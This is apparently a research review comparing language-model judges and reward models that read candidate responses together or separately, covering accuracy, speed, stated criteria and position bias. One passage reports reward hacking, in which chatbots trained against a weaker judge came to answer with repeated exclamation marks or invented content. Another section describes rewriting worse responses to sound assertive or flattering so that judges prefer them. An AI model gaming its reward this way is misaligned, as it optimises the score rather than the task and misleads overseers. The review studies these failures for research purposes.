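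In *Set-Encoder*, Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) found no clear gain from sharing information between passages when ranking search results by relevance. Their model processes each passage as a separate input but adds a summary token to each, which the other passages' tokens can draw on. The summary tokens all have the same position number, so the order of the passages has no effect. Averaged over four tests, the larger version of the model had an nDCG for the top ten results of 0.760, compared with 0.756 for an almost identical model of the same size without this sharing.

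The linked model apparently did not use the other passages. To teach it to share information, Schlatt and colleagues added a training task, spotting a duplicated passage. When they then changed the goal so that a passage lost credit for repeating one ranked above it, the linked model beat the separate one.

The likely reason is that assessors had labelled the relevance of each passage independently, while novelty depends on the other passages. Joint reading should therefore help a preference judge most when a response's merit depends on the other responses, or when one response contains evidence about another. It should help less with a criterion like politeness, which can be judged from the response alone. The result also suggests that a model with access to all the candidates may still score them separately.

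### Judges given one, two or four responses at once

Zero-shot judges can be given responses together or separately without any training. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers several media, GPT-4o-mini chose the right response 69.2% of the time when it compared two responses directly, and 51.0% of the time when it rated each one separately and the higher rating won.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found a similar gap for translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly when it rated each translation separately, and 70.1% when it read and ranked the whole group together (usually up to four translations).

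Much of this gap may come from ties. Yang, Cheng and colleagues found that judges rating translations separately often gave the top rating to several translations of clearly different quality. The paper's accuracy measure counts a tie as an error unless the labels are also tied. A scalar head also scores each translation separately, but its scores can differ by tiny amounts, so they rarely tie.

Their trained models support this explanation. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

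| Trained judge | Average over six tests | Five ordinary tests | Idioms, slang and specialist terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, separate | 62.1 | 62.8 | 58.8 |
| Written reasoning and rating, separate | 48.6 | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| Written reasoning and ranking, together | 64.4 | 62.5 | 73.9 |

Of the two judges that reason in writing, the one that reads all candidates together scores 16 points higher than the one that reads them separately. However, the separate judge also had worse training labels, because it learned from Gemini's separate ratings, which were less accurate than the joint ones. The joint judge's entire lead over the scalar head comes from the test with idioms, slang and specialist terms.

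This experiment also tested the judges on new languages. All three had trained only on translations between Chinese and English. The joint judge beat the scalar head by 2.6 points on English-to-German translations and by 0.3 points on English-to-Russian translations. If joint reading made judges much better at handling unfamiliar material, these leads should have been larger.

Yang and colleagues asked 13 judges to pick the best of four responses in two ways. In one, the judge compared all six possible pairs, and the response with the most wins came first. In the other, the judge read all four responses together and named the best. These are the results for six of the judges.

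| Judge | Images: six pairs | Images: all four | Videos: six pairs | Videos: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 61.7 | 57.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0 | 52.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

On images, InternVL3-78B lost 12.9 points and R1-Reward lost 18.8 when they read all four responses together. The other 11 judges lost about 0.2 points on average. GPT-5's gain of 0.4 points is one prompt out of 240. For a strong judge, reading all four together gave about the same accuracy with one run instead of six.

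R1-Reward is the only one of the six models trained specifically as a reward model, and it was trained to compare pairs. Judging four responses at once differs from that training, which may explain why its scores fell on both tests. InternVL3-78B's drop is harder to explain, since its score didn't fall on videos. It is also the largest open model in the comparison, so size doesn't prevent the drop.

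### Speed

The trained joint judge is faster than separate scoring because it processes the prompt only once. With two responses, it took a little over half the time. With four, it was 3.9 times as fast on videos and about twice as fast on images. The speedup is larger for videos because they fill most of the input. For Molmo2-4B, the average input was about 12,500 tokens on the video tests and 2,600 on the image tests. As the number of responses rose from 2 to 16, the joint judge's running time stayed nearly constant, while the separate judge's grew in proportion.

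Most of this speed gain doesn't require joint comparison. Under a causal mask, the model's internal results for the prompt don't depend on the response that follows, so a judge that scores responses one at a time could store and reuse them. Bito and colleagues' restricted model also scores all its candidates in one run, without using information from one candidate to score another. A fair speed test would compare the joint judge with one of these two alternatives.

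### The reinforcement-learning test

Yang and colleagues then used their judges to train Molmo2-4B as a chatbot. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the chatbot write several answers to each prompt, in this case four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Only differences within the group matter, which suits a joint judge because its scores are meaningful only within one run. Training ran for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts. A GPT-4 judge then rated the chatbot's answers on three benchmarks.

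| Chatbot | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Trained with the joint judge | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Trained with the separate judge | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

Training a chatbot with the joint judge raised its WildVision win rate by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 points for the separate judge. The chatbot trained with the joint judge also kept its performance on 24 standard image and video benchmarks, while the one trained with the separate judge got worse on several.

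Yang and colleagues tried four training set-ups with the judge that scores responses separately, and report results for the most stable one. In two of the others, the chatbot learned to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as reward hacking. One chatbot came to answer everything with repeated exclamation marks, and the other's rate of invented content rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. They conclude that separate scores are an unstable reward and that comparative scores avoid the problem.

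None of the four runs with the separate judge used the same training settings as the joint judge's run, which weakens that conclusion. The joint judge's run updated all the weights of the chatbot's language model. The best run with the separate judge updated only a small set of added weights, at half the learning rate, so a smaller improvement is unsurprising. Both runs with reward hacking had a penalty of 0.02 for drifting from the original chatbot, compared with 0.05 for the joint judge's run, and a weaker penalty makes reward hacking easier.

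The separate judge was probably also less accurate, since the only average the paper gives for a separate Molmo2-4B judge is 54.0%. A less accurate judge would provide a worse training signal whether it read the responses together or one at a time. Training with a joint judge and a separate judge of equal accuracy would show whether comparative scores have an advantage beyond accuracy.

Reading all candidates together may make the scores less noisy. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested this with judges that write out their verdicts. The judges scored the same eight answers to each of 500 prompts four times. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 when the judge scored answers separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. Variance measures consistency rather than accuracy, and it also depends on how widely each method spreads its rewards. The result doesn't carry over directly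 to Yang and colleagues' judges, which compute their scores without random sampling.

### An experiment that would separate input, read-out and loss

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several design choices, so it can measure the effect of each one while the others stay fixed. Existing studies cover the following combinations of input and read-out.

| Read-out | Each response read alone | Responses read together |
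|---|---|---|
| Number from a new output layer | Scalar heads in most of the studies | Yang and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; Mahan and colleagues' PairRM |
| Probability of a label token | Razin and colleagues' "Yes" judge; monoT5 | *GRAM*; Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*; Mahan and colleagues; duoT5 |
| Written reasoning, then a verdict | Yang, Cheng and colleagues | Yang, Cheng and colleagues; Mahan and colleagues |

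No study covers all six cells with the same language model and data. Mahan and colleagues come closest with four, but do not test a judge that reads one response and gives its verdict in words. Yang, Cheng and colleagues cover three and do not test a joint judge with a numerical output. Neither paper tests the label-token read-out with both inputs.

Many comparisons change the row and the column together. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained a scalar head and a joint label-token judge on the same data, starting from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The joint judge's average on RewardBench was 87.1, against 84.7 for the scalar head. Almost all of the gain came from the Reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 94.7%, and either change could be responsible. (Their joint judge scored 98.3 on Chat and 65.8 on Chat Hard, which supports the suspicion that *GRAM* lists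 another model's scores under its name.)

The loss is a third factor. Sun and colleagues vary it for judges that read one response, and Yang and colleagues vary it for a joint judge in their Plackett-Luce test. A full experiment could cross two inputs, three read-outs and two losses, one that compares responses and one that labels each response as good or bad, for a total of 12 judges per language model. All of them would need the same records and instructions, and each would need its own learning-rate search, because a shared rate could handicap some designs.

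The effect of joint reading for a given read-out is then a simple difference:

gain = accuracy when reading together − accuracy when reading alone

In Yang, Cheng and colleagues' translation results, judges giving written verdicts scored 64.4 when reading the candidates together and 48.6 when reading them one at a time, a difference of 15.8 points. Their scalar head, which read each translation alone, scored 62.1. If a joint judge with a numerical output scored 65, joint reading would add only 2.9 points for that type of output, and most of the 15.8 would come from the weakness of separate written ratings. If it scored 78, joint reading would be valuable with either type of output.

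In a smaller first experiment, researchers could retrain Yang and colleagues' judge with attention between the responses switched off, as Bito and colleagues did for recommendations, without changing the loss, output layer or data. Training each version several times would show whether a gap as small as Qwen's 2 points is more than chance. Researchers should then test both versions separately on familiar records, new topics and new criteria, which Yang and colleagues' six benchmarks don't distinguish.

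## How released judges cope when the criterion is stated or changed

Several public benchmarks vary the criterion and test judges from many developers. In the two that allow a fairly close comparison, a scalar head did better than a joint-comparison judge of similar size. A judge's training data and the form of its verdict seem to matter at least as much as whether it reads the responses together.

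A judge may have to apply a criterion the user has written down, apply one that contradicts most people's taste, or guess one that nobody has stated. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

### Where the criteria come from

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets: the pairs with opposing criteria from Pitis and colleagues, the benchmarks in *Omni-Reward* and *RMGAP*, and RABench from *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

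| Dataset | Who wrote the criteria | Same responses under opposing criteria | How the labels arose | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, before the responses | Always | GPT-4 Turbo wrote each response to fit a criterion | Scalar heads, separate ratings, one joint judge |
| *Omni-Reward* | Three PhD students, from the prompt | Not by design | The students chose the winner | Scalar heads, zero-shot and trained joint judges |
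| *RMGAP* | Language models, after reading the responses | Always | Each request targets one response | Scalar heads, separate and joint zero-shot judges |
| RABench | Researchers, by hand | No | Four language models ranked the responses and two people checked | Scalar heads, joint judges |

*RMGAP* has 1,097 cases, each with four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model read all four and wrote a separate request to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting legal documents, and a long, chatty one suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. The requests describe a situation without naming the style, so the judge has to infer which style fits. A judge that ignores the request scores at chance, which is 50% on pairs and 25% when picking the best of four.

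RABench is easier to do well on without reading the criterion. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 criteria, which they call principles, and reserved 50 for the benchmark. They told ten chatbots to follow each principle, so every principle has its own responses. A judge can therefore beat chance by preferring whichever response is better in general. A version of their own judge trained and tested without any principles still ordered 67.4% of pairs correctly, so that figure is a better baseline for RABench than 50%.

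### Applying a stated criterion

*Omni-Reward* includes a scalar head that does well when given the criterion as text. The head reads the criterion in a system message (an instruction placed before the prompt), followed by the prompt and one response. A second trained judge reads both responses, writes its reasoning and picks one. The paper's benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, such as answering questions, describing videos and generating images.

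The published averages are 73.7% for the scalar head and 69.7% for the joint judge, but the joint judge has no scores on the two audio tasks. These are the results for the other seven tasks, with ties excluded.

| Judge | Training pairs | Text task | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head on MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 317,000 | 85.8 | 74.5 |
| Joint judge with reasoning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10,000 | 81.8 | 69.7 |
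| Zero-shot MiniCPM-o-2.6 | None | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| Zero-shot Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 80.9 | 67.4 |
| Zero-shot Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 88.3 | 76.7 |

The scalar head had about 30 times as much training data, which could easily explain its 5-point lead. Still, the scalar head started from the weaker of the two language models and came within about 2 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best zero-shot judge in the comparison. The students wrote their criteria from the prompt, so the objection that a criterion merely describes one of the responses applies less to this result.

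The scalar head needed criteria in its training data. For 69,000 of the 317,000 training pairs, GPT-4o had written a preference to favour one response. Without those pairs, the scalar head's accuracy on a version of the text task that allows ties fell from 75.3% to 54.9%, below the untrained language model's 61.4%. A scalar head that learns only general preferences may therefore be worse at following criteria than the model it came from.

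Pitis and colleagues found a similar effect of training. Their fine-tuned scalar head was almost always right on new pairs from its own dataset. On Multifaceted Bench, where the criteria are system messages from another group's dataset, it scored 78.7%, compared with 67.9% for the same scalar model before fine-tuning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4 Turbo, which also rated each response separately, scored 68.7% and 64.0%. The only judge in the study that read both responses together, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus-2, scored 64.4%.

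*RMGAP* provides a closer comparison of designs because several of its 24 judges use the same language model, Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Reads | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scalar head (Skywork-Reward-V2) | One response | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Zero-shot, probability of "Yes" | One response | 67.1 | 44.3 |
| Zero-shot, written ranking | All four | 57.8 | 33.7 |
| Zero-shot, written rating from 1 to 10 | One response | 45.0 | 21.6 |

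The untrained model did best when it read one response at a time and its probability of "Yes" was the score. This was 9 points better than having it rank the responses together. The joint ranking was in turn 13 points better than written ratings of one response at a time, but ties between ratings count as errors, as in the translation tests, and probably explain much of this apparent advantage of reading together. The older Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern, with 66.8% for "Yes", 58.2% for the ranking and 43.8% for ratings.

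Joint ranking improves greatly with model size. Qwen3-235B reached 69.8% on pairs and 49.3% on best of four, level with the 8-billion-parameter scalar head. The scalar head may have matched the larger model because it was trained on preference data and the larger model was not. The eight scalar heads in *RMGAP* also vary widely, from 50.0% to 70.0% on pairs, although all have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

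The scalar head and Qwen3-235B as a joint judge were equally accurate, but the scalar head was far more stable. Across *RMGAP*'s three wordings of each request, the scalar head kept the four responses in the same order in 58.0% of cases, compared with 16.3% for Qwen3-235B when it ranked them jointly and 40.0% when it rated them separately. *RMGAP* attributes the low figure for joint ranking to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders, but a scalar head's scores also have to produce one of those 24. Another possible cause is that the joint judge received the responses in a random order. If that order changed between wordings, the measure mixes sensitivity to wording with position bias.

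### What RewardAnything adds

On RABench, joint judges do perform better. RewardAnything-8B reads the principle, the prompt and all the responses in one input, reasons in writing, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. It ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, scored 71.3% without further training. Three scalar heads scored 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4%, about what a judge can achieve on this benchmark without seeing the principle.

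These scalar heads were trained on general preference data, whereas RewardAnything was trained on 150 other principles. The labels also favour some of the judges. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 (80.7%) were among the four models whose combined rankings became the labels, and a nearly identical procedure produced RewardAnything's training labels. The two human annotators accepted or rejected whole rankings and agreed with each other 89% of the time, so they would catch gross errors but probably miss a bias that the four models share.

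Yu and colleagues argue that scoring responses separately overlooks relative differences and generalises less well. They did not test this by training a scalar head on their principles. They did vary the training of their joint judge, and its accuracy on RABench changed a lot:

| Version of the joint judge | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9 |
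| Trained on pairs instead of longer lists | 73.2 |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3 |

The full version trained with GRPO, the method from Yang and colleagues' chatbot experiment, which here reinforced the evaluations that best matched the labels. Training penalised mistakes between very different responses more than mistakes between similar ones. If the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, for example, swapping the first two is worse than swapping the last two. Replacing GRPO with imitation of the correct output lowered performance by almost 20 points, more than the gap between the full version and any of the scalar heads, so joint input alone doesn't guarantee good results on new principles.

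### More detailed criteria can make judgements worse

A judge also has to be able to apply the criterion it is given. Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything different principles on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a correct but short response is compared with a wrong one that is detailed and well formatted. The judge was 82.5% accurate when told to consider only correctness, and 81.6% accurate when told to use length only as a tie-breaker. It was notably less accurate when told to give length and correctness equal weight, as expected, because that principle does not match the labels.

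Surprisingly, the criterion "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" could do worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred". Adding rules for resolving conflicts, such as always preferring a correct short response to an incorrect long one, produced the largest gain. When the criterion lists qualities without ranking them, the judge apparently falls back on its own ranking.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, also found that more complex helpfulness criteria tended to lower the accuracy of generative judges. They suggest that the criteria made the task harder, or that no universal standard of helpfulness exists. The labelling method may be another reason. GPT-4 wrote five key features of a good answer to each request, then scored the responses against them. A long general definition of helpfulness could distract a judge from those features. In that case, the drop would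 be weak evidence of how well judges follow a criterion that the labels do reflect.

*RMB* covers 49 kinds of request and more than 18,000 pairs, but it does not test the same pair under opposing criteria. Neither design clearly wins on its leaderboard. GPT-4o came first overall with 73.8%, and Starling-RM-34B, a scalar model, came third with 71.2%. On pairs that test helpfulness, the scalar Eurus-RM-7B scored 81.8% and GPT-4o 81.5%.

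Among the top ten judges, the rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so judges that did better on one standard tended to do worse on the other. Some of this difference has little to do with judgement, because generative judges' own safety rules sometimes led them to give neutral answers about harmful material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on helpfulness pairs, at 83.8%, but was behind both GPT-4o and Starling-RM-34B on harmlessness.

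### Criteria that contradict common taste

A judge can score well on a stated criterion by following its usual preferences if the criterion agrees with them. Pitis and colleagues ruled this out by instructing judges to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. They added this instruction to their Chatbot Arena votes and to Preference Bench, a set of 1,998 pairs that GPT-4 generated. The table gives the share of verdicts that match the original labels. A judge that matches 77% of them without the instruction should match about 23% with it.

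| Judge | Arena, no instruction | Arena, "prefer bad" | Preference Bench, no instruction | Preference Bench, "prefer bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, 7B | 77.6 | 64.8 | 89.4 | 50.5 |
| Same scalar head after training on opposing criteria | 77.2 | 51.8 | 91.3 | 29.3 |
| Scalar head, 13B (UltraRM) | 77.1 | 71.9 | 88.8 | 46.7 |
| Zero-shot Llama 3, 8B, separate ratings | 72.7 | 69.8 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
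| Zero-shot Llama 3, 70B, separate ratings | 77.8 | 35.2 | 91.6 | 30.8 |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 Turbo, separate ratings | 72.0 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| Joint judge, 7B (Prometheus-2) | 70.6 | 61.8 | 95.0 | 71.1 |

The instruction barely changed the small Llama model's verdicts but reversed most of the large one's. Both rated responses separately with the same kind of prompt, so the difference comes from the model. Training on pairs with opposing criteria also had a large effect, taking the 7-billion-parameter scalar head most of the way to a full reversal on Preference Bench. On the Arena votes it reached only 51.8%, so the instruction cancelled its usual preferences without reversing them. By comparison, it reached 98.5% on criteria like those in its training data.

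Prometheus-2, the only joint judge, did worse than the fine-tuned scalar head on both sets. But it had trained on data similar to Preference Bench, so it may have learned to favour the usual labels there. One model is also too little evidence to assess the joint design. In Jia and colleagues' controlled comparison, training on opposite labels removed most of the bias towards the popular choice in both designs.

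The hardest part of RM-Bench tests whether a judge can overcome a learned preference for long, polished responses. Six scalar heads scored between 35.3% and 56.1%, while Qwen3-8B reached 74.4% and RewardAnything-8B 84.4%. These two joint judges clearly led, but they were also told to put accuracy first and could reason in writing. The scalar heads had not learned to use such an instruction, and Yu and colleagues took some of the comparison scores from earlier papers. The result is therefore good evidence that instructions and reasoning help, but only weak evidence about the effect of reading responses together.

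A fairer test would use pairs of responses that people have judged under several conflicting criteria. One response may be more logical, while the other contains fewer invented details. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements for multimodal models in *Multi-Crit*. Training a scalar head and a joint judge on the same written criteria, then testing both on these conflicts, would show whether the choice of design matters.

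### Guessing an unstated criterion

When a user states no criterion, a judge has to infer one from other evidence or fall back on average taste. Pitis and colleagues analyse this as two separate sources of error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses, and let c be the user's real criterion. The judge's estimate of the difference is Δ̂(c) if it knows the criterion and Δ̂(ĉ) if it uses a guess, ĉ. Then

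|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the judge is given the correct criterion, and the second is the change in its estimate when it uses a wrong guess instead. Suppose the true difference is 2, and the judge estimates 1.5 with the correct criterion and 0.5 with its guess. The total error is at most 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. Training the judge to assess responses more accurately can reduce the first term, but reducing the second requires better information about the user.

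A separate model can infer the criterion from a user's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label their test pairs as each user would. With no information about the user, their scalar head matched 52.8% of the labels. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile from some of each user's earlier choices and gave it to the scalar head as text. Accuracy rose to 63.7% with two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32, close to the 80.3% reached with the original profile. The scalar head improved while still scoring each response separately. Real users are probably less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo playing a role, so the gain from 32 choices could be smaller in practice.

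Without any such evidence, the ranking of judges depends heavily on whose taste supplies the labels. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten released reward models, all of which score responses separately. They collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and rescaled every model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each two models, they selected the ten pairs of answers with the largest

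discrepancy = |score gap from model 1 − score gap from model 2|

If one model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 and the other scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the score gaps are 0.7 and −0.2, and the discrepancy is 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better. With 45 combinations of models, this took 450 verdicts instead of the 10,000 needed to judge every pair of answers.

The resulting order differs substantially from the order on RewardBench 2, and it also differs from the orders on the other benchmarks in this comparison. The last column shows how often each model agreed with Claude on its disputed pairs, so it is not an ordinary accuracy.

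| Scalar model | *RMB*, overall | *RMGAP*, pairs | Luo and colleagues, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 60.2 | – | 91.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | – | 67.3 | 49.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 64.6 | – | 48.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | – | 70.0 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 68.0 | 24.9 |

The 27-billion-parameter model ranked first of ten on the disputed pairs but near the bottom on *RMB*. The model in last place was the best of seven scalar models at predicting LMArena votes in Jia and colleagues' experiment. The six models share a design, and five of them have 8 billion parameters, so neither design nor size explains the reversals.

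Claude judged the pairs by one fixed list of seven qualities, which includes both conciseness and depth. Three researchers also judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time, so the standard is not peculiar to one model. In one case, however, a reward model preferred the shorter of two answers about lemmings and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues count this as length bias, though a user who wanted a brief answer might agree with the reward model.

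The selection method may also affect the ranking. A single extreme score squeezes the rest of a model's rescaled scores together, which makes the gaps between them small. The largest discrepancies are then mostly pairs on which the competing model is very confident, which could favour that model. The ranking stayed stable over five runs with different prompts and chatbots, but this bias could be present in every run. Rescaling each model's scores by the typical size of its gaps would be a simple check.

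Users may list several criteria without saying how important each one is. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave judges the exact scores of two responses on each criterion, so the judges did not have to assess the texts themselves. If A is better on clarity and B on depth, and there is no rule for which matters more, the criteria do not determine a winner, and a careful judge should report that. Six open-weight models, working without written reasoning, judged correctly whenever one response was better on every criterion or the two were equal. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named an unsupported winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

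Current reasoning models have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues also tested four of them on conflicts from MultiPref, a public preference dataset, giving them an explicit rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid cases, and open-weight models did so in as many as 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Joint comparison cannot fix this, because the missing information is in neither response. A scalar head has the same problem. It will almost always score one response at least slightly higher, and a system that keeps only the winner discards the size of the gap.

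## Order effects and inconsistent verdicts in joint comparison

A joint judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which response comes first. Researchers test for this by changing an irrelevant detail and counting how many verdicts change. Swap tests, which reverse the order of the responses, don't need human labels, because if a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, at most one of the verdicts is right. Zero-shot judges change anywhere from about 10% to more than half of their verdicts in these tests. Few studies have run the same tests on trained joint judges.

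### Swapping the two responses

Position bias has two common measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. Net position bias is the distance from one half of the share of verdicts, over both orders, that favour the first-placed response. Suppose a judge flips on 20 of 100 pairs and picks the first-placed response in both orders on all 20. The first-placed response then wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%, so the net bias is 0.10. If the judge instead favours the first place on ten of those pairs and the second place on the other ten, the net bias is zero, but the flip rate is still 20%.

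Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 general models from nine providers and measured flip rates for 16 of them. Brocai and Becker (*Pair Difficulty Matters*, 2026) had six small models compare texts from two educational datasets. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers chatbot responses that contain advertising. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models. All the judges in these studies were zero-shot.

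| Study | Judges | Material | Verdicts that change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 16 models | MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons of chat answers) | 9% (median) |
| Norman and colleagues | The same 16 | JudgeBench (350 pairs with a correct answer) | 17% (median) |
| Brocai and Becker | Five of the six models | School texts and student essays | 16–27% |
| Brocai and Becker | Gemma-3-4B | School texts and student essays | 66–78% |
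| *LLMAdBench* | Eight models | Responses with advertising | 31% on average, 24% at best |
| Awuni and colleagues | Four model families | Pairs of responses | 55% |

Random errors alone can't produce a 55% rate of inconsistent verdicts. If a judge picks response A with probability p in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. As Awuni and colleagues point out, a higher rate requires a preference for one of the positions.

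The studies also count inconsistent verdicts differently. *LLMAdBench*, for example, allows ties and treats a change from "A" to "tie" as an error. Flip rates also depend on how hard the pairs are for the judge. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, but they got about 96% of its answers right, so these pairs weren't hard for them.

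In Norman and colleagues' test, net position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. Newer models were not always less biased, since GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the much older GPT-4o. These figures may not hold for models that reason before answering, because the researchers switched off built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable.

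Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal order effects. Qwen3-8B had the highest bias of the 21 judges, yet its repeated verdicts were almost identical, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

A model with little order bias on one dataset can also have a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a dataset of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The model chose the summary shown second both times for 794 pairs, and the one shown first both times for one pair. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, at 68 to 38.

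There is much less evidence on trained judges. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues reported a swap test.

### Making the worse response sound better

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial changes could make a judge prefer a response it had rejected. They used four zero-shot judges, all Llama or Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from the human-judged part of MT-Bench (1,689 first-turn responses). They then had a language model rewrite the rejected response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep its facts and mistakes.

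The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they read both responses together, but their preference changed in only 9% of cases when they rated each response separately from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, and the large models were about as susceptible as the small ones. Position bias is an unlikely explanation because the pairwise verdicts combined both orders.

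The rating scale may account for some of the difference. If a rejected response rises from 5 to 6 and its rival already has a 6, the result is a tie, which may not count as a switch. A second experiment is more convincing because its comparisons have a right answer. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, and compared a response that followed all three with one that broke some. Making the rule-breaking response more assertive hardly changed the accuracy of separate ratings, but it sharply lowered the accuracy of pairwise verdicts when the response broke one or two rules.

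This doesn't mean that separate ratings are better in general. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on ordinary pairs and on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other only looks better. For instance, when a user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence, one response describes a robotic vacuum cleaner and the other lists many uses of AI across several industries.

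| Judge | LLMBar: separate | LLMBar: together | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: together | RewardBench Chat: separate | RewardBench Chat: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |
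| Prometheus-2 7B (trained) | 48.9 | 39.2 | – | – | – | – |

Judges did better on ordinary pairs when they read the responses together, but worse on adversarial pairs. The loss was smaller for more accurate judges, falling from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 points (only six pairs) for GPT-4o. It may be smaller still for current models, although Tripathi and colleagues did not find that larger models were less affected. Prometheus-2, the only judge trained on judging tasks, lost 10 points on the adversarial pairs, so such training does not necessarily prevent the loss.

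The judges often noticed the flaw and still chose the worse response. Jeong and colleagues read the reasoning behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the worse response's weaknesses. The judges seem to have difficulty weighing a flaw against a more attractive style.

### Adding or replacing a third candidate

A third response can change how a judge orders the other two. Tripathi and colleagues gave zero-shot Llama 3 models three responses from UltraFeedback, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two changed. When the replaced response came last in the prompt, the order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals could be ordinary variation between runs, since the test had no control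 that kept all three responses the same.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) compares its results with the variation between identical runs, but it concerns classification rather than judging responses. The model, Jev, assigned bank customers' messages to categories. Adding one category changed its top choice in 5 to 6% of cases, or 15% when the new category paraphrased an existing one. For messages where the choice was already close, the rates were 14 to 16% and 31%, respectively.

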